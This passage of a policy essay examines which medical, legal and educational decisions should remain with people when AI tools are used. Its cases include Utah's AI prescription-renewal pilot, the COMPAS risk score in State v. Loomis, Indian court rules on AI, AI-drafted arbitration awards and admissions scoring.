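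Recommendations also make it hard to separate facts from values. Suppose a woman has a slow-growing tumour. With surgery, 92% of patients like her are alive after five years, but 30% have a serious lasting side effect. With regular monitoring, 89% are alive and only 2% have such a side effect. All four figures are facts, but software will put surgery first if it ranks the options by survival and monitoring first if it ranks them by side effects.

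For every 100 patients, surgery prevents three deaths within five years but causes 28 additional serious side effects, so it is the better choice only for someone who considers such a side effect less than about a ninth as bad as dying within five years (3 ÷ 28 = 0.107). If the screen ranks surgery above monitoring, somebody has already made that comparison for the patient, as somebody did when setting the 15% limit for discharging patients.

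The doctor can disagree with the ranking, but in *When Medical AI Works Well*, Inmaculada de Melo-Martín (2026), a philosopher at a medical school, doubts that this leaves the doctor in the same position as before. A recommendation has the hospital's approval and statistical evidence behind it, so a doctor may have to give reasons for rejecting it but not for accepting it. She also says that even a bare risk score can turn "you may want to consider this" into "how could you ignore this?" A patient who declines further tests may feel irresponsible, and the doctor who agrees with her may feel negligent.

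The distinction between fact and value is therefore still useful for sorting questions, but not for dividing the work between people and software once the software has ranked the options. One remedy is to show the four figures without a ranking and ask the woman what matters to her first. But whoever designs the screen still chooses which figures to show, and leaving out side effects would favour surgery just as effectively as a ranking.

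In *Computer Says*, Starke, Drogt and Jongsma propose that the system mark a "scope boundary" wherever a good recommendation would also need the patient's own experience. This differs from a warning about uncertainty, because the software might estimate a patient's chance of survival very precisely and still have no information about how she coped with her last operation. The marker could prompt the doctor to ask her, although a doctor who sees it on every screen will probably stop noticing it. It would work best if it named the missing information, such as "no record of how the patient tolerated earlier surgery".

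Another danger is that AI could encourage doctors and patients to discuss health only in quantities that a machine can process, as Mittelstadt (2021) warned in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Doctor-Patient Relationship*, a report for the Council of Europe. The woman might then never mention that she cares for a disabled son and cannot spend six weeks recovering.

### Prescribing without a doctor in Utah

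Utah has started testing whether AI can make some treatment decisions alone. In January 2026 it signed an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* describes the company's system as "the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills". The system can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed professional has already prescribed it. Mondaq's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* puts the price at $4.

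The system was only advisory at first. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. According to Mondaq, the system may act alone once physicians have checked its first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which they review a random sample of about 10%. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an analysis in a medical journal, instead describes a check on the first 250 patients, which would be a much weaker safeguard for a programme that covers 192 drugs.

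The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system had gone live, and in April it called on the state to suspend the programme immediately. Its members argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement, because the patient may need a different dose, have developed a side effect or have started another drug that interacts with the first. A patient who keeps renewing without this check could spend months or years on the wrong treatment. Public Citizen, a consumer group, argued similarly. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that each such agreement is a "controlled test".

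The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) gave a fuller answer in May. It compared the system with current practice, in which busy clinicians often approve refill requests from a queue with little review of recent test results. Utah already lets pharmacists supply an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's permission. About 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider, and some of them may run out of medicine. The memorandum cites an estimate that not taking prescribed medicines is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States.

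These comparisons weaken the board's argument, since a doctor who clears 50 requests in a lunch break does not make a fresh clinical judgement on each one. But the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy concedes that a pharmacist can talk to a customer face to face and an emergency doctor can examine a patient. It also admits that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which Doctronic's system treats.

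The best part of the memorandum sorts decisions by drug. The programme already excluded controlled substances, injections and drugs that require routine laboratory tests. After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns, the office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. For some blood thinners, it proposed that the system ask about bleeding before each refill and send any patient who reports it to a physician. A physician would also see every patient taking these blood thinners at around day 90. Sorting by drug is more useful than arguing over whether "prescribing" belongs to doctors, because renewing a blood thinner carries very different risks from renewing a stable patient's blood pressure tablets.

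In early results from renewals that physicians had reviewed, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician, TechTarget reports. Yesil (2026), in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, reports that reviewers agreed with the system in 91% of cases at first and in 97% after a second review. If the 97% figure applies to the renewals it recommended, physicians would still object to about 22 of the 720 it would recommend in every 1,000 requests. Once the system acts alone, a 10% sample would catch only about two of those 22, after the patients had received their drugs. Yesil also warns that agreement does not prove safety. The reviewers may have missed the same problems as the software, and only a study that follows patients over time could show how many came to harm.

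In autumn 2026 Utah went further and allowed AI to issue first prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a programme run by Nolla Health for adults with non-severe acne. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system prescribes alone and a physician reviews the day's prescriptions afterwards. In the last stage, a physician checks only a weekly sample. The system can prescribe only creams and other skin treatments from a list that people have approved in advance. If a physician objects to a cream the next morning, the patient can be told to stop using it, usually before it has done much harm, but reviewing prescriptions afterwards would be reckless for a drug that can kill within hours.

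It is unclear whether federal law allows any of this. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically do not let AI handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived the requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) signalled that it would not intervene. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules. FDA inaction would not necessarily protect the company if a patient sued.

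### Mental capacity and the end of life

Before a patient can refuse treatment, a doctor sometimes has to judge whether the patient can make that decision. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, the patient must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a choice. Software could help by flagging a drug that causes confusion or by comparing the patient's memory test with last year's. But the central question is whether the patient can weigh this particular choice, and a doctor usually finds that out by discussing it with them.

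The same Act forbids treating someone as incapable merely because their decision is unwise. A ranking of treatments could undermine that protection. If the software gives surgery a score of 94 out of 100 and the woman with the tumour refuses it, a tired doctor may wonder whether she has understood. A system trained on past assessments would also learn from any doctors who had mistaken disagreement for confusion. These are strong reasons to leave the judgement to a person and to keep treatment scores, though not necessarily other AI output, out of the assessment.

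Near the end of life, the factual question is how long the patient is likely to survive with and without treatment. Predictions can help, for instance by prompting a doctor to ask about a patient's wishes while the patient can still answer. But a prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. Suppose software predicts that 100 patients on ventilators will die, and doctors therefore switch off the ventilators. All 100 die, and the software's record looks perfect, even if ten would have recovered with continued treatment. Nobody can discover the mistake from those records, so hospitals should not treat such a system's high measured accuracy as a reason to let it decide.

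The patient should decide whether a few more weeks on a ventilator are worth having. When the patient is unconscious, doctors usually ask the family what he or she would have wanted. David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed studies of such predictions in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006) and found that relatives and other surrogates were right 68% of the time. In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor", which would estimate a patient's wishes from those of similar people.

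If such a predictor were right more often than the family, ignoring it would mean giving more patients treatment they did not want. This is the best argument for using AI in a decision that seems to be purely about values, because what a patient would have wanted is a fact about them, even if nobody can ask them now. But some people would rather have their wife decide, even if she might guess wrong, and she may remember a conversation from last month that no survey recorded. The predictor should therefore advise the family, unless the patient asked in advance for it to decide.

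### Who approves the payment?

A patient and doctor may agree on a treatment and still need an insurer or a government agency to pay for it. Arkansas, for example, pays for carers who help disabled people wash, dress and eat at home. Until 2016, a nurse from the state's Department of Human Services assessed each person and used professional judgement to set their hours of care. The department then adopted an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their answers to a questionnaire, and the group determined the hours. A nurse still asked the questions but could no longer change the result.

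Several people whose hours fell sued the department. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the new method because the department had probably failed to give the public proper notice that a formula would replace the nurses' discretion. The ruling did not establish that only a nurse may set the hours, and the department could try again if it announced the change properly.

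A formula has some merit, since two nurses may give different hours of care to people with the same needs. But no questionnaire covers everything, and the nurse who saw that a man could not reach his own bathroom had no way to act on it. The number of hours also depends on how much the state is willing to spend, and a formula can make that value judgement look like a measurement. It would have been better to let the algorithm suggest a figure and allow the nurse to change it with written reasons.

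Some states now forbid insurers to leave refusals of treatment to AI. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, lets insurers use AI to help review requests for treatment, but only a physician or another qualified professional may refuse, delay or change care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. The review must consider the patient's own records. Texas passed a stricter law in 2025 that forbids using an automated system to make such a refusal "wholly or partly".

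Both laws restrict refusals but let insurers approve treatment automatically. This makes sense, because a mistaken approval mainly costs the insurer money, while a mistaken refusal can harm a patient's health. The California rule still depends on how much time the physician has for each case. A physician who confirms 400 refusals in an eight-hour day spends about 1.2 minutes on each, which is hardly enough to open the patient's records.

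### Could a doctor have a duty to obey?

Court rulings could also end the AI's advisory role. If a doctor rejects the advice of a more accurate system and the patient comes to harm, the patient may sue for negligence. If courts held doctors liable every time this happened, doctors could still disagree with the system in theory, but the legal risk would be too great for them to do so in practice.

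English law does not go that far. Under the *Bolam* test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what they did, and the later case of *Bolitho* added that this opinion must have a logical basis. Berz uses these tests to work out what a doctor may, must and must not do with AI that has a better record than people:

- A doctor may use the system if regulators have approved it, the patient has given informed consent and it suits the case.
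- A doctor must normally use it if, in addition, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance to the health service, has endorsed it, and its makers have disclosed what it is for, what data it learned from and where it performs badly.
- A doctor may have to follow a particular recommendation if all of this is true and the system also shows, in terms a clinician can use, why it made that recommendation.
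- A doctor must not rely on it blindly, for example outside its intended purpose or when other evidence contradicts it.

In Berz's scheme, a doctor never has a duty to follow an AI system's advice merely because the system has better statistics. She reasons that a system can improve results on average while doing worse for a minority left out of its training data, and that doctors cannot responsibly act on advice they have no means of questioning. Even when every condition for the duty holds, a doctor may depart from the advice by giving a reason, such as a feature of the patient that the system was not designed for, but "mere unease" is not enough.

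This last requirement is reasonable but could exclude some of what doctors are there to notice. When the woman with pneumonia hesitates before saying she can manage at home, her doctor may feel only unease at first. The rule would work if the doctor then asked another question and wrote down the answer, but the hospital would need to allow time for this.

If doctors had a strict duty to follow the better system, it would no longer be advisory, since its output would settle every disagreement. Berz's milder version keeps it advisory in law, but doctors' own interests may still lead them to defer to it. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 60% chance that the system is wrong about a patient. Overriding it is better for the patient. But if the doctor expects to take all the blame for a mistaken override and only half for a mistaken agreement, agreeing is safer for the doctor, because the expected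 share of blame is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for agreeing and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for overriding. De Melo-Martín expects roughly this split, with the hospital and the supplier sharing the blame only when the doctor followed the system's advice.

*Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care* (Aiersilan, 2026) describes a "dual liability exposure" in which a physician can be liable both for following wrong AI advice and for failing to use an accurate tool. Lawton and colleagues fear that doctors will become "liability sinks", much like the "moral crumple zones" that Yeung warned about. A supplier might encourage this through its terms of service. Doctronic's terms stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the malpractice clause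 and lifting the cap for renewals, arguing that the company was in effect exercising clinical judgement.

Aiersilan would treat the doctor and the AI as a single unit responsible for the diagnosis. This does not solve the problem, because the software has no money or licence to lose, and a court would still have to divide the damages between the doctor, the hospital and the supplier. He also suggests that hospitals formally protect doctors who override a flawed recommendation. That would leave out doctors who had good reasons to override advice that later proved correct, and they need the protection more.

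Berz's proposals on records are more promising. She wants doctors to document how they weighed the software's output whether they accepted, modified or rejected it, which would remove part of the penalty for disagreeing. Courts could also draw conclusions against a hospital that didn't keep the records it should have. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co*, the court judged a worker's evidence more favourably because the employer had never carried out the noise checks required by law. For serious disagreements, she suggests asking a second physician, which takes time but gives the first one some support for an unpopular decision.

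### Telling the patient

Patients cannot object to software's part in a decision if they do not know about it. Lee Rodriguez (2026), in *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, imagines a patient whose trusted doctor reports that an MRI scan shows no tumour. Weeks later, the patient discovers that an algorithm had ruled out cancer. Rodriguez argues that American law did not require anyone to tell the patient, and proposes an Algorithmic Disclosure Rule to change that.

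Under this rule, doctors would have to tell patients when AI "crosses from background tool to meaningful participant" in a judgement about diagnosis or treatment. The argument rests on *Canterbury v. Spence*, an American case that requires doctors to disclose what a reasonable patient would consider important. Rodriguez points out that courts already treat a change of surgeon, a trainee's involvement or an outside firm's reading of a scan as relevant to consent. On this view, a patient has the same interest in knowing that part of the judgement came from software. The rule would not require anyone to explain how the software works, and it would not give patients a veto over the software or a right to purely human care.

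It is hard to decide how much software must contribute before patients should be told about it. Software that drafts the radiologist's conclusion is clearly a meaningful participant, but software that put the scan sixtieth in the reading queue may have affected the patient more. Hospitals might respond by adding a sentence about AI to every consent form, which would tell patients nothing about their own case. Berz offers a more specific test for part of the problem. If doctors know that a system performs worse for a group the patient belongs to, English law may require them to disclose the extra risk of a wrong diagnosis. One weakness is that a lack of testing in that group would not by itself trigger the duty, which gives suppliers a reason not to test.

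Disclosure is most useful while the patient can still act on it. A patient who is told that software ranked surgery first based on survival alone can ask how monitoring compares on side effects. Being told only that "AI may be used in your care" gives the patient no reason to ask about this.

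## Which legal decisions should stay with people?

Court clerks schedule hearings, lawyers and judges look up the law, and judges decide which witnesses to believe. In a criminal case, the judge may also have to predict what the defendant will do next and choose a punishment. Courts increasingly let AI do the work that a second person can check in minutes. They are much stricter about the rest, though they disagree about whether AI should advise on it or not be used for it at all.

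### Research and case management

The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026) would apply to every court and tribunal in the country. The court's AI committee released them for comment in June. They were still a draft in late November, according to a Hindi article from the news outlet Jagran (2026). The draft would let courts use AI to schedule hearings, transcribe and translate, find precedents and summarise documents. Courts would have to presume in favour of adopting such tools, and anyone who refused one would have to record reasons. Penn, by contrast, wanted enthusiasts to have to justify each system before a court or hospital installed it.

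The presumption is reasonable for transcripts, because the people who were in the room can correct them. Scheduling needs more care. The draft lets software help decide which cases come first, and the order matters as much as in a radiologist's queue, because a man awaiting a bail hearing stays in jail longer if his case is moved down the list. The High Court of Gujarat, in western India, allows AI to schedule cases only from anonymised facts such as the type of case and the judge's workload, according to its 2026 policy, reproduced on TaxGuru. This prevents favouritism, but it could also hide a good reason to hear someone sooner.

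In legal research, the best-known danger is that a language model will invent a precedent. Chambers, a legal publisher, describes an Indian trial court that relied on fabricated cases in *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao*. Outside the courts, a state tax officer admitted in August 2026 to using AI to draft an order that cited non-existent judgments, according to Bar and Bench's *Gujarat High Court flags use of AI-generated case laws in tax orders*. These errors are easy to prevent, because anyone can look up a citation. The national draft requires "reasonable care" in checking AI output, but lets the responsible officer skip the check by recording reasons in writing. For a citation, writing those reasons would take about as long as looking up the case.

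Cases that a research tool misses are harder to catch than cases it invents. If the tool finds nine genuine precedents for the landlord and overlooks the only one for the tenant, checking the citations won't reveal the omission. A good lawyer for the tenant may find the missing case, but many tenants don't have a lawyer to look for it.

Some courts have therefore told judges not to use AI for research at all. News Arena India reports that the chief justice of the Punjab and Haryana High Court barred judicial officers from using tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini for research or for writing judgments. One of that court's judges had earlier used ChatGPT when deciding a bail plea, which SpicyIP's *Bench and Bot* (2025) says caused "heated controversy". The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix C* lists milder guidance for judges in England and Wales, which advises them against using chatbots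 to find law they cannot verify independently but accepts that the tools can help to summarise text.

### The COMPAS score in *State v. Loomis*

The leading case on risk scores in criminal courts began in 2013, when Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with five offences connected to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing him, the judge received a background report that included his COMPAS risk scores.

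Northpointe had designed COMPAS to help corrections staff place, supervise and treat offenders. The software compared Loomis with people who had similar histories, using his criminal file and an interview with him. It scored him from one to ten on his risk of offending before trial, of reoffending in general and of reoffending violently, and all three scores were high. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender went to prison or how severe the sentence should be. The judge still cited the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision, when ruling out probation. Loomis received six years in prison and five years of supervision.

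Eric Loomis appealed, arguing that the score had violated his right to due process, the right to a fair legal procedure. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) rejected all three of his arguments.

Loomis first argued that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and that he could not check the score because Northpointe kept its formula secret. Bradley answered that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers about his record and argue that the resulting score was wrong. This reply is weak because Loomis could confirm that he had 12 earlier arrests, as the report listed, but could not find out whether the formula gave them too much weight.

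Loomis also argued that a score based on group data denied him an individual sentence. Bradley accepted that this might be true if the score determined the sentence, but thought a judge could consider it alongside other information. Finally, Loomis objected that COMPAS took his sex into account. Bradley replied that men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored sex would be less accurate for both. Bradley also said Loomis had not shown that the sentencing judge relied on his sex.

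The court did limit what judges could do with the score. They could use it to help divert low-risk offenders from prison, to assess whether someone could live safely under supervision in the community, and to set the conditions of that supervision. They could not use it to determine whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it could not be the deciding factor on whether community supervision would be safe. Judges also had to explain which other factors independently supported the sentence. Finally, every report containing a COMPAS score had to warn the judge that:

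- Northpointe had kept secret how the software weighed its factors and calculated the scores.
- The scores could identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies had raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately classed minority offenders as high risk.
- The software compared defendants with a national sample, nobody had completed a study to validate it for Wisconsin, and such tools needed constant monitoring.
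- Northpointe had developed COMPAS for the corrections department and not for sentencing.

### Could the warnings keep the score advisory?

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result and clarified that a judge could "consider" COMPAS, by weighing it with everything else, but could not "rely" on it, which would mean depending on it. Her distinction closely matches the one between an advisory and a decisional role. However, an observer cannot easily tell whether a judge is considering COMPAS or relying on it.

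The Wisconsin court decided this partly because it accepted the trial judge's account of his own reasoning. He had said at a later hearing that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. He may have been right, but he could not be sure, because he had already seen three high scores when he chose the sentence. A judge who wrote down a provisional sentence before seeing the score would have much better evidence of whether it affected the final one.

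A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *State v. Loomis* (2017), argues that the warnings were unlikely to make judges usefully sceptical. A judge who reads that studies have "raised questions" about minority offenders does not learn how serious the problem is. The comment cites an investigation which found that COMPAS falsely labelled black defendants as future criminals at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. Even a judge who knew this figure could not correct an individual score without seeing the formula. The comment also predicts "anchoring", in which people let an available number influence a later judgement even when the number is weak evidence. It recommends stricter measures, such as excluding tools with secret methods.

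The court's limits also conflict with each other. Two men whom a judge would otherwise send to prison could have the same crimes and records but different COMPAS scores, a two and a nine. The judge may use the low score to divert the first man from prison. The second man then goes to prison because his score was higher, even though the judge has not formally used it to imprison him. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor quoted in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, similarly said that a high score will make a minimum sentence much less likely when all else is equal.

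Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have required judges to explain on the record the strengths, weaknesses and relevance of any risk tool they considered. This is better than a printed warning because an appeal court could examine the explanation. But she admitted that her own court had struggled to understand COMPAS and "needed all the help it could get", though it had refused a brief from Northpointe, the tool's developer. A trial judge with a dozen people to sentence in a morning is unlikely to understand a risk tool better than a supreme court with months to study one case.

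Abrahamson cited a 2014 study in which a model that used only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests predicted arrests as well as COMPAS. If that holds for Wisconsin, the state could publish a four-item score without losing accuracy. Defendants could then see how much each arrest had counted. Publishing the score would give the defence a specific argument against relying on it too heavily, though it would not stop a judge from doing so. The warnings gave the defence no such argument, so they could not have kept the score advisory by themselves.

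### Bail, parole and India's ban on risk scores

The case against using COMPAS is weaker for parole than for sentencing. Parole boards are mainly concerned with what a prisoner will do after release, while a sentence must also reflect how much punishment the crime deserves, which no forecast can determine. In bail decisions, judges also have to predict whether the accused will return for trial and stay out of trouble until then, but the law still presumes that person innocent.

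American courts generally permit risk scores for these decisions, and Bradley noted that some states require judges to have them even at sentencing. She defended the practice by arguing that judges otherwise rely on intuition. India's draft, by contrast, would ban risk scores "for any purpose in Court processes", including flight risk, reoffending, bail and the credibility of witnesses. This is exclusion in Penn's sense, but no authority could relax the ban, and it is much stricter than anything he proposed for a particular decision.

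The ban makes most sense for credibility, because courts seldom discover afterwards who was lying and so could not test the software. It is harder to defend for flight risk, because court records show which people released on bail came back, so researchers could at least test a score on them. Without a score, a judge still has to guess whether the accused will return, and nobody records the guess in a form that anyone can check. A better rule would ban flight-risk scores until a court had published them and tested them on local cases.

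The draft is also oddly lenient about sentencing. It would allow AI output if the judge treats it as "advisory only" and evaluates the matter independently. A judge could therefore consider a software recommendation of four years in prison, but not a software estimate of how likely the defendant was to reoffend. The rule should be the reverse, because the probability is an estimate of fact, while a recommended sentence already includes somebody's view of how much punishment the crime deserves.

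### Finding the facts

When two witnesses contradict each other, usually no later test, like a biopsy, can show which one the judge should have believed. Software cannot build a record of being right more often than judges when nobody knows the right answers, so Moor's argument for the better decider gives little support to automation here. The argument is stronger for narrow questions that experts can test, such as whether two recordings contain the same voice. In those cases, a party can present the software's result as evidence, and the other side can challenge it.

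Courts disagree about whether AI may help a judge read the evidence. Gujarat bans AI from sorting evidence, filtering it for relevance or summarising testimony, but India's national draft would allow AI to summarise documents. In 2025 a British tax judge, Christopher McNall, said he had used AI to summarise the parties' documents in a dispute over disclosure. He checked the summaries, did not use AI for legal research and said he had evaluated the arguments entirely himself. He thought the case was suitable partly because he did not have to assess any witness's honesty.

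An omission from a summary can change the outcome of a case. If a witness says that the streetlight was broken, but the summary reports only that she recognised the attacker, a judge who relies on the summary may convict the wrong man. Gujarat requires officers to read the original document before acting on an AI summary of it. This requirement removes most of the time saved, but the summary can still help officers find their way around a long file.

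### Inconsistent sentences

The best argument for giving software a part in sentencing is that the length of a sentence depends too heavily on which judge hears the case. In a study published in 1974, Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge gave the same case files to 50 American federal judges. For one man convicted of extortion, the sentences ranged from three years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine.

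In 2020, courts in the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak began using software that recommends sentences for certain offences, including drug possession. Magistrates can depart from the recommendations. The software could reduce differences between magistrates' sentences, but it could also lead more magistrates to repeat an old injustice. If past judges punished poor defendants more harshly, recommendations based on their sentences would probably be harsher for poor defendants too.

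Showing a judge the range of sentences in similar cases would be safer than recommending a number, because the judge would have to work out where the defendant belonged in the range and could not simply accept an answer. A screen might show that sentences in 40 such cases ran from two to seven years, with half below three and a half. A judge who was about to impose nine years would then have to think about what made this case worse. Someone still has to decide which cases count as similar, and judges may be drawn to the middle figure, as they were to the advisory federal guidelines.

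### Who writes the reasons?

Reasons matter more in a judgment than in most other decisions, because appeals and later cases depend on them. In Wisconsin, a judge who imposes a sentence "without the underpinnings of an explained judicial reasoning process" makes a legal error. Writing the reasons down also tests the judge's own view. A judge may feel sure that a tenant has broken her lease, start to explain which clause she broke, and find that no clause covers what she did.

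A judge who signs machine-written reasons may never make that discovery. A language model can write fluent reasons for either side. If the judge asked it to explain why the landlord should win, when it could have argued just as persuasively for the tenant, the tenant learns very little from the text about why she lost. An appeal court would then examine an argument that played no part in the decision.

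Clerks already draft many American judgments, however. In *Crinion v IG Markets* (2013), the English Court of Appeal found that a judge had taken 94% of the words of his judgment from the winning side's written submissions. It criticised him but let the judgment stand because it was satisfied that he had considered the other side's case. By that standard, machine-written reasons could be valid if the judge had worked through the case first. But AI makes it easy to skip this work. A judge who signs 50 drafts in a 40-hour week has 48 minutes for each case, including reading the file.

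The rules that courts have made for themselves in 2025 and 2026 deal with this in different ways:

| Court | Who decides or answers for the decision | May AI write the reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court of India, national draft | "the human judicial authority shall be the determinative authority in all adjudicative decisions" | Not on the list of permitted uses, so a court would need prior written approval |
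| High Court of Gujarat | "Each judge remains fully and personally responsible for every order" | No, "even if subsequently reviewed by a judge" |
| England and Wales, guidance | Judges are "personally responsible for material which is produced in their name" | No express ban |
| Supreme Court of New South Wales, guidelines | Judges must formulate their own reasons | No, and judges may not use generative AI to edit or proofread them either |

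Other Indian courts have similar rules. The Kerala High Court's policy of July 2025, the country's first, forbids district judges to use AI to reach any finding or judgment "under any circumstances", according to Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI*. The High Court in Jammu and Kashmir held that judges are solely responsible for the accuracy of the orders they write, as Verma (2026) reports in *HC cautions Judicial Officers against blind reliance on AI, unverified citations*.

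Making judges responsible for whatever they sign is useful when someone finds an invented precedent, because the judge cannot blame the software. But it does not make judges think through the case, since they can accept full responsibility for a draft after reading only its last page, and nobody will know if the draft is competent. Gujarat and New South Wales have the right aim in requiring the reasoning to be the judge's own.

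Gujarat's rule would be hard to enforce. Its judges may use AI to outline a judgment and improve a draft's language, provided the legal analysis remains theirs. A judge could type ten rough sentences, ask for better language and receive ten polished pages with several new arguments. A more workable rule would require the judge to record the result and the main reasons before any software started drafting. The court could keep that note and compare it with the final judgment if someone complained.

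### Backlogs and small claims

Keeping decisions with judges disadvantages everyone still waiting to see one. India's courts have over 50 million pending cases, and The Leaflet's *What is the Kerala HC’s new AI policy all about?* repeats an estimate that clearing them at the current pace would take more than 300 years. Delay also favours one side. If a widow waits 15 years for a ruling on land her neighbour has occupied, the neighbour has the use of it during that time even if the widow wins.

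But courts could shorten the queue considerably without letting AI decide anything. Clearing 50 million cases in 300 years means finishing about 167,000 more cases a year than arrive. If 20 million new cases arrived each year, completing 5% more cases would add about a million a year and clear the backlog in roughly 43 years. Faster transcripts and better scheduling might produce that gain if clerical work is what delays judges. They would help much less where the main problem is a shortage of judges, which The Leaflet also mentions.

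The argument for letting software decide is stronger for small claims, because many of them never reach a judge. A tenant whose landlord wrongly keeps a £400 deposit may give up if the court fee, a day off work and several months of waiting seem worse than losing the money. If software doesn't decide her claim, it may never be decided. Courts already decide some claims without a judge considering who is right. In England, someone who sues for a fixed sum can usually obtain judgment automatically if the other side does not respond in time.

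A court could let software propose a decision in such cases and give either side a free hearing before a judge if they rejected it. If people objected in one case in five, judges would hear 200 of every 1,000 claims and the other 800 would end within days. But some people might not object even when the decision was wrong. A landlord with 60 flats would soon learn when objecting was worthwhile, while a tenant with one claim might assume that the software had applied the law correctly. The court should therefore have a judge review a random sample of the unopposed decisions and publish the software's error rate.

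British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal shows that people can get much of this benefit while a human still decides. It handles small claims of up to $5,000 online, using software to guide people through the process and leaving the final decision to a tribunal member. Any court that wants to automate the decision should first show that a service like this would not be enough.

### AI-drafted awards in arbitration

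Arbitration has moved further than the courts in using AI. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the two sides argue entirely in writing. If both sides agree to use it, the software assesses the claims and drafts an award. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and issues the final version.

The parties' agreement answers some of the objections to machine-written judgments. Two building companies arguing over an unpaid invoice are not asking anyone to decide in the public's name, and they may reasonably prefer a cheap answer this month to a more careful one next year. But they also give up most of their chance to appeal. Courts in most countries rarely overturn an award merely because the arbitrator got the facts or the law wrong, so the human reviewer may be the last person who can correct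 a mistake.

Much of the saving comes from reducing the time a person spends on the dispute. If a human arbitrator would have spent 20 hours and the review takes two, the price can fall sharply. Two hours is enough to check the arithmetic and quotations, but not to read 600 pages of site records and notice what the draft omitted. The association could address this by telling the parties how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they change the result.

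Consent matters most when AI decides a case without a party's agreement. In 2025 a consumer asked a federal court in California to set aside an award in his dispute with the games company Valve, alleging that the arbitrator had handed the decision to AI. He had agreed to arbitration by accepting the company's standard terms. Even if such terms mentioned an AI arbitrator, accepting them would be much weaker consent than the two building companies gave, because hardly anyone reads an arbitration clause before buying a game.

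## Which educational decisions should stay with people?

Schools and universities decide whom to admit, what grades to give, which classes students join and sometimes who must leave. Software can advise on these decisions, much as it advises doctors and judges. But schools also exist to develop students' judgement. A student who gets the right answer from software may learn nothing, even though a patient recovers just as well when the doctor got the right treatment from software. Using AI can therefore keep students from developing judgement even when the AI's advice is correct and a teacher makes the final decision on every grade.

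### Do admissions officers follow the score?

Selective universities use software to help staff get through thousands of applications, a use that European Union law lists as high-risk. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested whether scores from such software sway the people who make the final decisions. Beside each application, admissions officers at a highly selective American university saw a score from one to ten that estimated the applicant's chance of admission, based on the university's past decisions.

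The researchers built two versions of the scoring model, one using a single year of past decisions and the other using two. The versions were about equally accurate overall, but they gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the researchers chose at random which version's score the officers would see. The officers saw no measure of uncertainty and did not know which version had produced the score. If they were following the score, applicants whose higher score was shown should have been admitted more often.

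Among the 14,305 applicants whose scores differed between versions, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.21). Lee and colleagues conclude that the data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. But only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so an effect of one point would still have raised their chances by about a quarter.

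The experiment also had no group of officers who worked without a score, so it cannot show whether having scores changed who got in. The results cannot show whether the officers ignored the score or used it but discounted small differences. The officers were experienced, and the university presented the score as a rough guide to which files to look at early, with no cut-off. A busier office that treated a score of three as a rejection might get very different results.

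Even if admissions officers can resist a score, somebody still has to decide what kind of class to admit. The models learned from past decisions, and their data included whether applicants had family ties to the university. If the university used to favour the children of graduates, a model could keep favouring them without anyone deciding that it should. The university's staff should make that choice openly, then check whether the scores reflect it.

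### Grades

Machines have marked multiple-choice tests for decades, and few people object, because anyone with the answer key can check the result. Essays are harder to mark because, as Moor noted, the standard is fuzzy. A student who gets a low grade therefore needs reasons from someone who has read her work.

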